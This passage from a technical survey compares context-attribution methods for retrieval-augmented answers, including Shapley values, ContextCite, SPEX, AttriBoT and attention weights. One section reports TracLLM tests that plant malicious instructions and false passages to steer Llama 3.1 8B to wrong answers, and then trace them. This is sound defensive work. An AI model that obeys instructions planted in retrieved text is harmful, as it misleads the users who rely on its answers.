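The linear formula and the Shapley value both give every document in the table a score of 2. A copy therefore gets the same score as one of two documents that are both needed, although deleting one copy leaves the gain unchanged and deleting E removes all of it.

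Leave-one-out does distinguish these pairs, but it fails to distinguish other cases. A copy gets the same 0 as an irrelevant document, and E gets the same 4 as a document that contains the whole answer by itself. The scores of E and F also add up to 8, twice what the two documents contribute together. No single score per document can separate all these cases, because they differ in how the documents combine.

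An example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues has this ambiguity. Asked which artist has worked with King Crimson and also released a solo album in 2011, Llama-3-8B answers Steven Wilson. ContextCite gives similar scores to the sentences that name the album (1.82), give its release date (1.79) and mention Wilson's work with King Crimson (1.46). Because the question has two parts, the model probably combined these sentences, but the scores would look the same if any one of them had been enough.

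### How a distractor can interact with a good document

D does the same harm in every prompt, but a real distractor's effect may depend on what else the retriever found. It may mislead the model only when no good document is present, because the model prefers the good document if it has both. Or it may do nothing alone but cancel a good document's effect, for instance by casting doubt on its figures. These are the log-odds of the right answer for a good document A and a distractor of each kind:

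| Documents in the prompt | Distractor misleads only without A | Distractor cancels A |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| Distractor | −4 | −2 |
| Both | 2 | −2 |
| Interaction | +2 | −4 |

In the first case, leave-one-out gives the distractor a score of 0, so it looks harmless. A scores 6, although it adds only 4 to an empty prompt. The other 2 points come from A preventing the harm the distractor would do without it. In the second case, A scores 0 and looks useless, although the model would answer correctly from it if the distractor were removed.

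The second case has an interaction of −4, the same as two copies of the answer. Distinguishing the two cases also requires the effect of each document alone. On its own, a second copy raises the log-odds by 4, whereas this distractor leaves them unchanged.

There is good evidence that distractors make answers worse on average. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) describes two studies from 2024. One found that distracting passages made answers worse but random passages didn't. The other found that RAG systems made more mistakes with irrelevant passages from strong retrievers than with those from weak ones, and *The Distracting Effect* supports this with further measures of how distracting a passage is.

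The average loss of accuracy from a distractor doesn't show how much of the harm depends on the other documents. If adding a distractor to a prompt that contains the answer lowers accuracy, the distractor may be canceling the good document's effect, or it may be lowering the log-odds in every prompt, as D does. Telling these two cases apart requires all four rows of the table for each question.

If irrelevant text had made the model misread the right passage, the gains from pruning are indirect evidence of cancelling. But the gains could also come from the shorter prompt, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't measure each distractor's effect with and without the supporting passage.

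### Adding pairs to the linear formula

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* calls it unrealistic to assume that retrieved documents are independent. The simplest remedy is to give the surrogate model a weight for each pair as well as for each document:

*ĝ*(*v*) = *b* + (sum of *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ over all documents) + (sum of *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ over all pairs).

The product *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ is 1 only if the prompt keeps both documents. Ordinary regression can still fit the formula, with the products as extra columns in the data.

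If we fit it to all sixteen subsets of the four-document example, each copy of the answer gets a weight of 3 and each pair of copies gets −2. D keeps its weight of −2 and has no pair weights. With D removed, the predictions are:

| Copies of the answer kept | True log-odds | Linear formula | Formula with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

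The share of variance explained rises from 64% to 91%. A's own weight rises from 1 to 3 because it is now A's effect in a prompt with no other documents, not an average over prompts, so it shouldn't be compared with the weights from ContextCite.

The fit still isn't exact, because the example also has an interaction among all three copies. Adding a weight for the triple makes it exact, with weights of 4 for each copy, −4 for each pair and +4 for the triple. When all three copies are present, these add up to the correct total, 12 − 12 + 4 = 4. The triple's weight is positive because the three pair weights subtract too much, not because the documents complement each other.

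The number of weights grows quickly with the number of documents. Besides the intercept, a model with weights for single documents and pairs has 55 for ten documents and 210 for twenty. For a hundred sentences, it has 5,050, or 166,750 with triples. Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as weights, so fitting a model to longer lists requires an assumption about which interactions matter.

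### Searching for a few large interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that only a few interactions are large, but don't assume which ones. Their method describes the model's output by Fourier coefficients, one for each set of sources. The coefficient of a set *T* is half of the following difference:

(mean output over subsets that keep an even number of *T*'s members) − (mean output over subsets that keep an odd number).

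For one source, the coefficient is −½ times its weight in the linear formula. For a pair, it is a quarter of their average interaction, which gives −0.5 for A and B. With *n* sources there are 2^*n* coefficients, and together they reproduce every output exactly. SPEX looks for the large ones without checking every set:

1. Choose a batch of 256 subsets by a random rule and run the model on each. From these outputs one can compute 256 sums, each of which mixes many Fourier coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
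2. Run the batch again after switching a chosen group of sources in every subset, so that kept sources become removed and removed ones become kept. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched sources.
3. Repeat this with other groups. The pattern of sign changes identifies the set. SPEX chooses the groups with an error-correcting code from digital communications, so it can still identify the set when the small coefficients disturb some of the signs.
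4. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums it contributes to. This may leave another large one standing alone, so continue until no more appear.

The full procedure uses three such batches and takes 21,504 runs for an input with 12 to 36 sources, and 31,488 for one with 93 to 215. For a short list of documents, it takes fewer runs to test every subset and compute every interaction directly, since fourteen documents have only 16,384 subsets and ten have 1,024.

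Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 100 questions from HotpotQA, where they removed sentences, and on 100 questions from DROP and 160 film reviews, where they removed words. Llama-3.2-3B answered the questions, and a version of DistilBERT, a small classifier, rated the reviews. The researchers replaced removed text with a token that stands for an unknown word. They then measured how well each fitted formula predicted the output for 10,000 random subsets, using *R*², the share of the variance explained. The pairwise formula became too slow for longer inputs.

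| Task and unit removed | Sources per input | Linear formula | With pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| | 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| | 128–255 | 0.43 | – | 0.67 |
| | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| Film reviews, words | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
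| | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |

The researchers fitted all the formulas to the same number of runs, so the linear one didn't do worse for lack of data. SPEX beat it in every group. Where the researchers could fit pairs, these accounted for most of the gain, and on HotpotQA inputs with 16 to 63 sentences, the pairwise formula did about as well as SPEX. But on the shortest HotpotQA inputs, adding triples raised *R*² from 0.63 to 0.77, and adding sets of four raised it to 0.84.

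Shapley values did worst as predictors. On two of the four HotpotQA groups, their *R*² was negative, so predicting the average output for every subset would have been more accurate. This can happen because KernelSHAP's linear model must match the values for the empty and full prompts. In the four-document example, KernelSHAP's *R*² is −0.21.

### Comparison with human annotations

HotpotQA marks the sentences that people consider necessary for each answer, at most three per question in this sample. Kang and colleagues took each method's ten strongest interactions and calculated the share of marked sentences in each. SPEX had the highest average share for every number of runs they tried, ahead of two methods that list all interactions of up to three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

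That example is impressive, since 128 sentences have 341,376 possible triples. The average is weaker evidence that SPEX finds the right combinations, because it counts how many sentences in an interaction are marked. Two marked sentences get full credit even if the answer also needs a third. A method also loses credit for finding an unmarked copy of a marked sentence, even if the model used that copy.

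Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a wrong answer. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever could only strain the person who pulls it. GPT-4o mini rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. The interactions pointed to the combination of both instances of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that this combination resembles the original problem, and that the model may be overfitted to that problem.

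Llama-3.2-3B answered the same puzzle correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which mentions the strain. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it contains the only reason not to pull the lever. This increase supports the negative scores but doesn't test any of the interactions separately.

### Learning the interactions with decision trees

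*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, reduces the number of runs with another assumption. The team noticed that when a large interaction involves several sources, smaller groups of those sources usually have large interactions too. In 20 samples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, they took the strongest interactions and left out one source at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had interactions among the strongest.

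Copies and necessary pairs both fit this pattern exactly. For the copies A, B and C, the Fourier coefficient is −0.5 for each document, each pair and all three together. For the necessary pair E and F, the coefficients of each document and of the pair have an absolute value of 1.

ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Run the model on random subsets, as in ContextCite.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones.
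3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep only the largest. About 200 were enough in the film-review and image-captioning tasks.
4. If it improves the fit on runs set aside for checking, re-estimate those coefficients by regression.

A decision tree can represent the museum question with two splits. The first is on whether the prompt contains E. If it does, the second is on whether it also contains F. The tree predicts 2 if the prompt contains both documents and −2 otherwise. Converting this tree gives a coefficient of −1 for E, −1 for F and +1 for the pair. Multiplying the first two coefficients by −2 gives each document's score of 2, and multiplying the third by 4 gives the interaction of +4.

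The tree finds this rule because splitting on E reduces its error even before it splits on F. If E had no average effect by itself, there would be no basis for splitting on E first. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten interactions of five sources each and no smaller interactions.

ProxySPEX was compared with SPEX and the lasso on film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. An input of 100 sentences took about 1,300 to 5,300 runs. On average, ProxySPEX reconstructed the outputs about 15% to 25% better than the lasso. Removing the sources it selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the lasso selected.

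On the film reviews and the images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to give equally accurate explanations. With the smaller numbers of runs, SPEX did no better than the lasso and often did worse. SPEX did better in the first paper, where it often beat linear formulas even with a sixteenth of its usual runs.

The paper is inconsistent about which model answered the HotpotQA questions. The main text names Llama-3.1-8B, and the appendix names Llama-3.2-3B.

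Butler and colleagues also looked for interactions between training images, using results from 300,000 image classifiers trained on different halves of a dataset. The images in the pairs that ProxySPEX labelled redundant looked alike. But it also labelled one pair of redundant images complementary, because they were part of larger interactions. The sign of a single interaction can therefore be misleading, as with the +4 for three copies of the answer.

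### Whether separate scores are good enough

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a linear formula usually predicts the effects of removal well, while Kang and colleagues found that it explains less than half of the variance for many questions. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation (LDS), which measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. The linear formula for the four-document example has an LDS of 0.84 but an *R*² of 0.64. The median rank correlation of 0.81 on Natural Questions would correspond to an *R*² of roughly 0.66.

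How well a linear formula works also depends on the task. The strongest evidence for linear formulas comes from news summaries and from questions about a single article, where a statement often has a few separate sources. The sources for HotpotQA's multi-article questions and DROP's arithmetic are more likely to depend on each other. ContextCite's weaker results for words in DROP are consistent with this.

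Some of the interactions that SPEX found may come from how it removes text. It replaces sentences with unknown-word tokens, and the model's response to a prompt with half its sentences replaced may not be additive, even if the model uses the sentences themselves additively. ContextCite deletes the sentences instead. It also measures effects in log-odds, while SPEX used log-probability per token for the questions.

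This explanation doesn't account for the advantage of interactions in ProxySPEX, where the linear formula stopped improving with more runs but the trees kept improving. The unusual prompts may have created some of the interactions, but the linear formula still missed a real pattern in the model's outputs. Adding interaction terms is therefore useful for predicting those outputs.

Many interactions between sentences come from grammar, as when "It reopened in 1996" relies on an earlier sentence to name the museum. Whole documents rarely depend on each other like this, which should make their effects more additive than those of words or sentences. But documents retrieved for the same question are more likely to repeat each other than two sentences from one article are, and repetition tends to make effects less additive.

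Neither SPEX nor ProxySPEX was tested quantitatively on whole retrieved documents. The best evidence at that level comes from Nematov and colleagues, who found that exact Shapley values miss about a fifth of the most damaging set. If the documents' effects on log-probability had simply added up, Shapley values would have missed none of it. Some of the misses may be near-ties between documents with little effect, so this fraction doesn't measure how often documents interact. ContextCite agreed closely with the Shapley ranking in the same experiments, but that doesn't show that the effects are additive, because both methods give each document a single score.

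For a particular answer from ten documents, one can compare the linear and pairwise formulas by fitting both to the same runs and measuring their errors on other runs. Some of these should leave out every copy of a given fact.

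## What the methods cost and how the cost is cut

Nearly all the computation in attribution goes into running the model, and comparing formulas on extra runs adds to it. The number of documents determines how many runs leave-one-out and exact Shapley values need, but the user can choose the number for a linear formula. ContextCite tested as few as 32 runs.

| Documents | Leave-one-out (*n* + 1) | Linear formula, smallest tested budget | Exact Shapley values (2^*n*) |
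|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 32 | 1,048,576 |

With five documents, running the model on all 32 subsets gives the exact leave-one-out scores, linear weights, Shapley values and interactions. Eight documents have only 256 subsets, which equals the largest number of runs ContextCite tested. Random sampling is therefore useful only when there are many sources, such as when scoring individual sentences or long lists of retrieved documents.

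These counts are for one answer, but some applications attribute many in a row. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back through the earlier turns of an agent's conversation by calling an attribution method repeatedly. Each call to ContextCite takes 64 passes over the conversation, so five calls take 320. A score based on attention weights takes one pass per call.

### From passes to computation

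Passes differ in length, so their number is only a rough guide to cost. Liu and colleagues use a common rule of thumb: running *T* tokens through a model with *P* parameters takes about 2*PT* arithmetic operations. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters answers from 20 documents of 200 tokens each. Ignoring the tokens of the question and the answer, the costs are:

| Task | Passes | Average prompt length | Operations |
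|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 1 | 4,000 tokens | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Leave-one-out removals | 20 | 3,800 tokens | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Random ablations | 32 | 2,000 tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Every subset | 1,048,576 | 2,000 tokens | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |

The 32 random ablations take less computation than the 20 removals because each keeps only half the documents on average. On hardware that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, the removals would take 106 seconds, the random ablations 90 seconds and all the subsets 34 days. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with all earlier ones. That work grows with the square of the prompt's length, so the rule underestimates the computation needed for very long prompts.

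### Reusing work between runs

AttriBoT, the system of Liu and colleagues, combines several ways to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires. The simplest works because a transformer's stored results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same documents, the model can process that beginning once and reuse the results. With 20 documents, removing the last one requires no reprocessing of the others, while removing the first requires reprocessing all 19. On average, this halves the number of operations, from 2*PT* × *n*(*n* − 1) to *PT* × *n*(*n* − 1), where *T* is now the length of one document.

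Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times with the cache. They recommend always using it, because the scores stay the same apart from small rounding errors.

Random ablations benefit much less from caching the full prompt. An ablation can reuse the cached computation only for documents before the first one it removes. When each document has an even chance of being removed, that is about one document on average. In the example, caching reduces leave-one-out to 5.3 × 10¹⁵ operations but the 32 ablations only to about 8.1 × 10¹⁵, so leave-one-out now needs less computation.

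Another saving comes from scoring groups before their members. Suppose an article has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each. AttriBoT removes one paragraph at a time, keeps the highest-scoring two, joins them into a shorter context and removes their 20 sentences one at a time. If each group has *H* sources and the method keeps a fraction *β* of the groups, the cost is

2*PT* × [(*n*/*H*)(*n* − *H*) + *βn*(*βn* − 1)].

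For this article, the bracketed term is 10 × 90 + 20 × 19 = 1,280, compared with 100 × 99 = 9,900 for plain leave-one-out, so the method is 7.7 times faster. If the number of groups kept stays fixed, the speed-up approaches *H* as the context grows.

The method assumes that a group's score is close to the sum of its members' scores. This held for HotpotQA paragraphs, with a correlation of 0.97, but it fails when documents duplicate each other. The size of the error depends on the grouping. In the four-document example, putting A, B and C in one group reveals the effect that leave-one-out misses. But if one group contains A and B and the other contains C and D, the groups score 0 and −2, and neither looks important.

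Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates from the input before computing the scores, so that the remaining copy gets the credit it would otherwise lose. However, the scores then describe the deduplicated prompt and can't show that the original contained another copy.

One could also try to estimate all the leave-one-out scores together from fewer runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to guarantee a given accuracy, under an assumption about the model's stability. For linear formulas, Pan and colleagues report that choosing each ablation based on earlier results saves up to 30% of the calls.

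### Scoring with a smaller model

Proxy modelling saves compute by scoring the answer with a smaller model than the one that wrote it. The large target model writes the answer once, and the smaller proxy model then computes how probable that answer is with and without each source. If the target has *P* parameters and the proxy has *P*′, the speed-up is *P*/*P*′, or nearly 9 times for a 70-billion-parameter target and an 8-billion-parameter proxy.

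This assumes that removals affect both models similarly. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found that Llama 70B's sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama proxy and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter one.

A more cautious version uses the proxy only to choose candidates. The proxy scores every source, AttriBoT keeps a fraction *α* of them, and the target model scores those again in a shortened context. The cost is

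2*P*′*T* × *n*(*n* − 1) + 2*PT* × *αn*(*αn* − 1).

The proxy's exact scores can now be inaccurate without doing harm, as long as it ranks the important sources high enough to keep them. On HotpotQA, which had about 41 sentences per question, the ten sentences that Llama 8B ranked highest included 85% of those with unusually high scores under Llama 70B. The other 15% never reach the target model, so the second stage can't correct those errors.

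For the 20 documents in the earlier example, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Operations | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain leave-one-out | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Cache | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2 |
| Five groups of four, keeping two groups | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 |
| 8-billion-parameter proxy, keeping five documents for the target | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 8-billion-parameter proxy alone | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 8.8 |

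The speedups combine because the cache avoids repeated work, groups reduce the number of passes and a proxy makes each pass faster. Liu and colleagues tested the combinations on roughly 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about Wikipedia articles) and QASPER (questions about research papers). The fastest combinations were more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out. By their estimate, attribution takes about a thirtieth as long as writing the answer.

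Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by mean average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks all the important sources above the rest. On HotpotQA, where they treated the sentences people had marked as evidence as the important sources, a 300-fold speed-up lowered this measure by only 10% compared with exact leave-one-out. But they also found that the shortcuts preserved agreement with people better than agreement with the target model's own scores. The 10% therefore understates the loss for anyone who wants to know what influenced the target model. A small model can identify the supporting sentence even if removing it affects the small model's output differently from the large model's.

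### How far a proxy's scores can be trusted

The later comparison by Chlenski and colleagues found much weaker agreement between models. Comparing the two results requires squaring AttriBoT's correlations, which gives the share of variation in one model's scores that the other model's scores explain.

| | Liu and colleagues | Chlenski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | HotpotQA questions | BoolQ questions, answered true or false |
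| What the models score | The answer that the target model wrote | Each model's own log-odds of "true" against "false" |
| Models | Llama 70B and smaller Llama models | All pairs of eleven models from four families |
| Shared variation in leave-one-out scores | 88% for the 8-billion-parameter proxy, 77% for the 1-billion-parameter one | 45% for the typical pair |

Little of the gap comes from pairing models from different families. On BoolQ, the typical figure was 49% for two models from the same family and 44% for two from different families. For Llama 3.1 8B paired with three larger Llama models, it was 45%, about half the 8B model's figure in AttriBoT's test. In AttriBoT, using Mistral 7B or Qwen 7B as the proxy for Llama 70B made the results somewhat worse, but the shortcuts still worked.

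Correcting for random variation between runs raises the 45% only to 45.5%, so that isn't the reason either. Chlenski and colleagues also removed sentences from the question and the instructions, which Liu and colleagues left in place. Counting only the passage's sentences lowers the figure to 40%.

The tasks are a more likely explanation. A HotpotQA answer is often a name or date stated in one or two sentences. Removing those sentences should lower the answer's probability under any competent model, while removing most others has little effect. A few large scores can then produce a high correlation even if the models' small scores differ. A "false" answer on BoolQ may instead depend on something the passage doesn't mention, which removing a sentence can't reveal.

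Results for individual questions support this explanation. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen 14B's answer depended on its most supportive passage sentence. Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence for 82% of questions in the top third and 47% of the others. In the top third, the sentence that shared the most words with the question was also GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time, so part of the agreement comes from easy cases. The pattern was much stronger for "true" answers than for "false" ones.

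In the top third, Qwen's scores still explained only 57% of the variation in GPT-4o's, so strong support from one sentence only partly closes the gap. Having both models score the same written answer probably helps too, but neither study measures that effect separately. A proxy that works well on questions with a short stated answer therefore needs retesting before use on yes-or-no questions or summaries.

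The proxy's scores can help decide when to run the target model. If they show that one sentence strongly supports the answer, the proxy's top choice is fairly reliable. If no sentence does, the target should score the sources itself. The proxy's confidence in its answer is a poor substitute for this check. Across two proxies and six targets, the proxy and target never agreed on the top sentence more often when the proxy was more confident.

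When a target model got a BoolQ question wrong and Qwen got it right, the two agreed on the top sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even among questions where Qwen's answer had strong support. This disagreement may be smaller with AttriBoT because its proxy scores the target's wrong answer instead of the proxy's own right one.

### Searching a long context

Leave-one-out becomes expensive for long contexts because both the number of passes and their length grow. Shapley estimates have the same problem, multiplied by the number of random orders. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduce both by searching for a fixed number *K* of influential passages and discarding the rest along the way:

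1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than *K* groups of passages.
2. Score each group as if it were a single source, for example by its Shapley value.
3. Keep the *K* groups with the highest scores and drop the others from the context.
4. Halve each remaining group and score again, until every group is a single passage.

With 200 passages and *K* = 5, the search begins with eight groups of 25, then runs five more rounds with at most ten groups each. Adding the groups one at a time in a random order takes at most 58 passes across all six rounds, compared with 200 for adding every passage separately. The prompts also get shorter as the search drops passages.

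TracLLM also changes the scores by averaging only the largest 20% of a group's effects across the sampled orders, instead of all of them. In the four-document example, A, B and C each have their full effect of 4 in a third of the orders, so with enough orders each would score 4 instead of 4/3. This makes influential passages easier to find, but the scores no longer divide the total effect among the documents.

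TracLLM also runs the search with two other kinds of score and gives each passage the highest of the three results. One is the leave-one-out score, and the other is the probability of the answer when the passage is alone in the prompt. For the 20 documents in the earlier example, testing every document alone takes only as much compute in total as one pass over the full prompt. Testing documents alone works well for copies, since each is enough by itself, but fails when the answer needs two documents together.

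Wang and colleagues tested the methods by planting text that made Llama 3.1 8B give a wrong answer. In one test, they inserted the same malicious instruction five times into long contexts from MuSiQue. In another, which used Natural Questions, they added five false texts per question to a collection from which the system retrieved 50 passages. Precision is the share of a method's top five passages that contained planted text. The times are averages per answer on a server with four A100 processors.

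| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue seconds | Natural Questions precision | Natural Questions seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Shapley, 5 orders (MuSiQue) or 10 (Natural Questions) | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 1,876 | 0.89 | 304 |
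| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out fails badly because the five planted texts are redundant, like the duplicates in the four-document example. TracLLM matches the Shapley estimate from 20 orders in about a fifth of the time on MuSiQue and half the time on Natural Questions. Its speed advantage grows with context length. At 40,000 words, the Shapley estimate took 18 times as long as TracLLM, although Wang and colleagues measured this on only one example.

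Scoring each passage alone takes the least computation of the methods in the table, about a hundredth of what TracLLM needs, and does almost as well. It does well in this test because each planted passage can usually produce the wrong answer without the others. In another test, Wang and colleagues planted two passages that worked only together. One gave Bob's favourite phrase, and the other told the model to output that phrase. Scoring each passage alone found 14% of the planted passages, and TracLLM found 95%. TracLLM's extra computation therefore helps when passages depend on each other, which a user can't rule out in advance.

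Removing the passages that TracLLM found also stopped most of the attacks. With three false texts per question on Natural Questions, the share of answers that matched the attacker's target fell from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% without an attack. This is good evidence that the search finds harmful text, but planted text has an unusually strong effect. The effects of ordinary retrieved documents may be smaller and harder to separate.

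Wang and colleagues prove that a search with Shapley values finds all the responsible passages in two idealised cases, provided *K* is large enough. The first is when any one of those passages is enough to produce the answer, and the second is when all of them are necessary. Real contexts can mix the two, with several copies of one necessary fact and a single copy of another. If a supporting passage and one that cancels its effect fall into the same group, the group may score close to zero and the search may drop both.

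The timings in the table also fit the earlier arithmetic. On Natural Questions, leave-one-out took about 0.65 seconds per removal and ContextCite took 0.36 seconds per ablation. At that rate, ContextCite's 32-ablation budget would have taken about 11 seconds instead of 180, but the scores would have been less accurate.

CAMAB can take longer than ContextCite even when it uses less computation, because it needs the result of each ablation before starting the next. TracLLM similarly needs the results of each round before starting another. Leave-one-out and ContextCite can do all their runs at once, given enough processors.

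### Paying for new answers

When a model returns no probabilities, it has to write a new answer, one token at a time, for every removal. In the AttriBoT experiments, producing an answer took an average of 18 GPU-seconds (seconds of one processor's time) on HotpotQA, where the prompts averaged 1,249 tokens. By the rule of thumb, reading such a prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, or under two seconds at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Writing therefore probably took most of the 18 seconds.

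For a commercial model, one can estimate the price relative to the original answer without knowing the provider's rates. Suppose the original request with the 20 documents used 4,000 tokens of input and 100 of output. Leave-one-out with one new answer per removal uses 76,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, so it costs 19 to 20 times as much as the original answer unless the provider discounts repeated input. Random ablations have prompts half as long on average, but each run generates a new answer, so 32 runs use 16 times the original input and 32 times the original output.

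Those figures are for one answer per removal. Sampling four per removal, as Zhou and colleagues did, would raise the computation for leave-one-out to nearly 80 times that of the original answer. Detecting smaller changes requires far more answers. With 100 for the full prompt and 100 for each removal, the 20 documents would require 2,100 answers.

TracLLM can also work from new answers by measuring their overlap with the original using BLEU, a score based on the word sequences that two texts share. The test with two planted texts used this version with GPT-4o mini, so the method can succeed without probabilities. But the planted answer was an easily recognised fixed phrase, "No idea". With longer answers, a change of wording alone would lower the score.

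## Testing attention weights against removal effects

Measuring the effect of removing documents requires extra runs of the model. Attention weights, which record how much each position in the text draws on each earlier token, are a possible substitute because the model already computes them when it writes the answer. If a document's attention weights matched the effect of removing it, one could score every document without removing any, at least for models whose internals are accessible. Several groups have tested this by comparing attention scores with measured removal effects.

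### From attention weights to one score per document

At the position where the model is about to produce an answer token, each attention head computes a query vector *q*. Every token *i* up to that position has a key vector *k*ᵢ and a value vector *u*ᵢ. The head compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights:

*a*ᵢ = e^(*q*·*k*ᵢ/√*d*) / (sum of e^(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) over all tokens *j* up to this position),

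where *d* is the number of entries in each vector. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors, the sum of *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ.

A large model has many heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so every answer token comes with 1,024 sets of weights. The usual way to turn them into a score for one document is:

1. For each head and each answer token, add up the weights on all the document's tokens.
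2. Average these sums over the answer tokens.
3. Average the results over all heads and layers.

Suppose a model with only two heads answers from the four documents of the earlier example, with these weights:

| | A | B | C | D | Question and other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.275 | 0.25 |

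The distractor, D, has the same average attention weight across heads as A. Taking the maximum over heads instead would put A slightly ahead, at 0.50 against 0.45.

Adding up weights over tokens also favours long documents. If every token had the same weight, a document of 400 tokens would score twice as high as one of 200. In the BoolQ experiments of Chlenski and colleagues, sentence length explained up to 30% of the variation in internal signals, such as attention, between sentences of the same passage.

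### Why attention and removal can disagree

Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a document pushes the model towards an answer or away from it. The model computes the weights at a position before it chooses the next token. If each answer is a single token, a document's attention score is therefore the same whichever answer the model gives, while its leave-one-out score can be positive for one answer and negative for another. In longer answers, the weights can differ at later positions, which follow different text.

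The weights also leave out what each token contributes. A head passes on *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, so a token with a weight of 0.6 matters little if its value vector barely affects the answer. If one token's value vector would add 0.5 to the log-odds at full weight and another's would add 10, then with weights of 0.6 and 0.1 they add 0.3 and 1.0, so the token with less attention contributes more than three times as much.

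Chlenski and colleagues describe the same problem at the model's last layer. For two one-token answers, the log-odds equal the dot product of the final representation with a fixed direction. A removal that changes the representation by Δ*z* therefore changes the log-odds by

(length of Δ*z*) × (length of the fixed direction) × (cosine of the angle between them).

Even a large change in the representation has no effect on the choice between the two answers if it is at right angles to the direction that separates them. Most of the measured cosines between the change and this direction were close to zero, and the largest were about 0.4, so removing text mostly changed the representation in ways that didn't matter for the answer.

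Information from a document can also reach the answer through intermediate tokens. Suppose the answer position puts a weight of 0.1 on document A and 0.5 on the last word of the question. If that word put a weight of 0.6 on A in an earlier layer, the indirect route has a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, three times the direct weight. An average of the direct weights counts the full 0.5 toward the question, including the 0.3 that traces back to A.

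Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, is meant to include these routes. It averages the attention weights across the heads in each layer, averages the resulting matrix equally with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the matrices across layers. It still leaves out the value vectors and the sign of each document's effect.

Redundancy also makes attention weights and removal effects differ, even if the weights describe the original run perfectly. Attention might indicate which of several copies the model used, but removals can't show this, so they can't confirm what attention suggests.

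### The dispute of 2019

Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's output before current language models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and that they could often change the weights substantially with little effect on the output. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set individual weights to zero and measured the effect. Larger weights predicted larger effects, but gradients predicted the effects better.

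Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the conclusion depends on how one defines explanation. They also argued that a fair test has to involve the whole model. Replacing the weights by hand while leaving the rest of the network unchanged doesn't show that a trained model would work equally well with those weights.

These papers mostly studied recurrent text classifiers with one or two sets of attention weights. They leave open how to combine the weights of a thousand heads, and how well the combined weights predict the effect of removing a whole passage. Setting one weight to zero is also a much smaller intervention than removing a document, because the document's content can still affect the output through other parts of the model.

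### Averaged attention works for one model and fails for another

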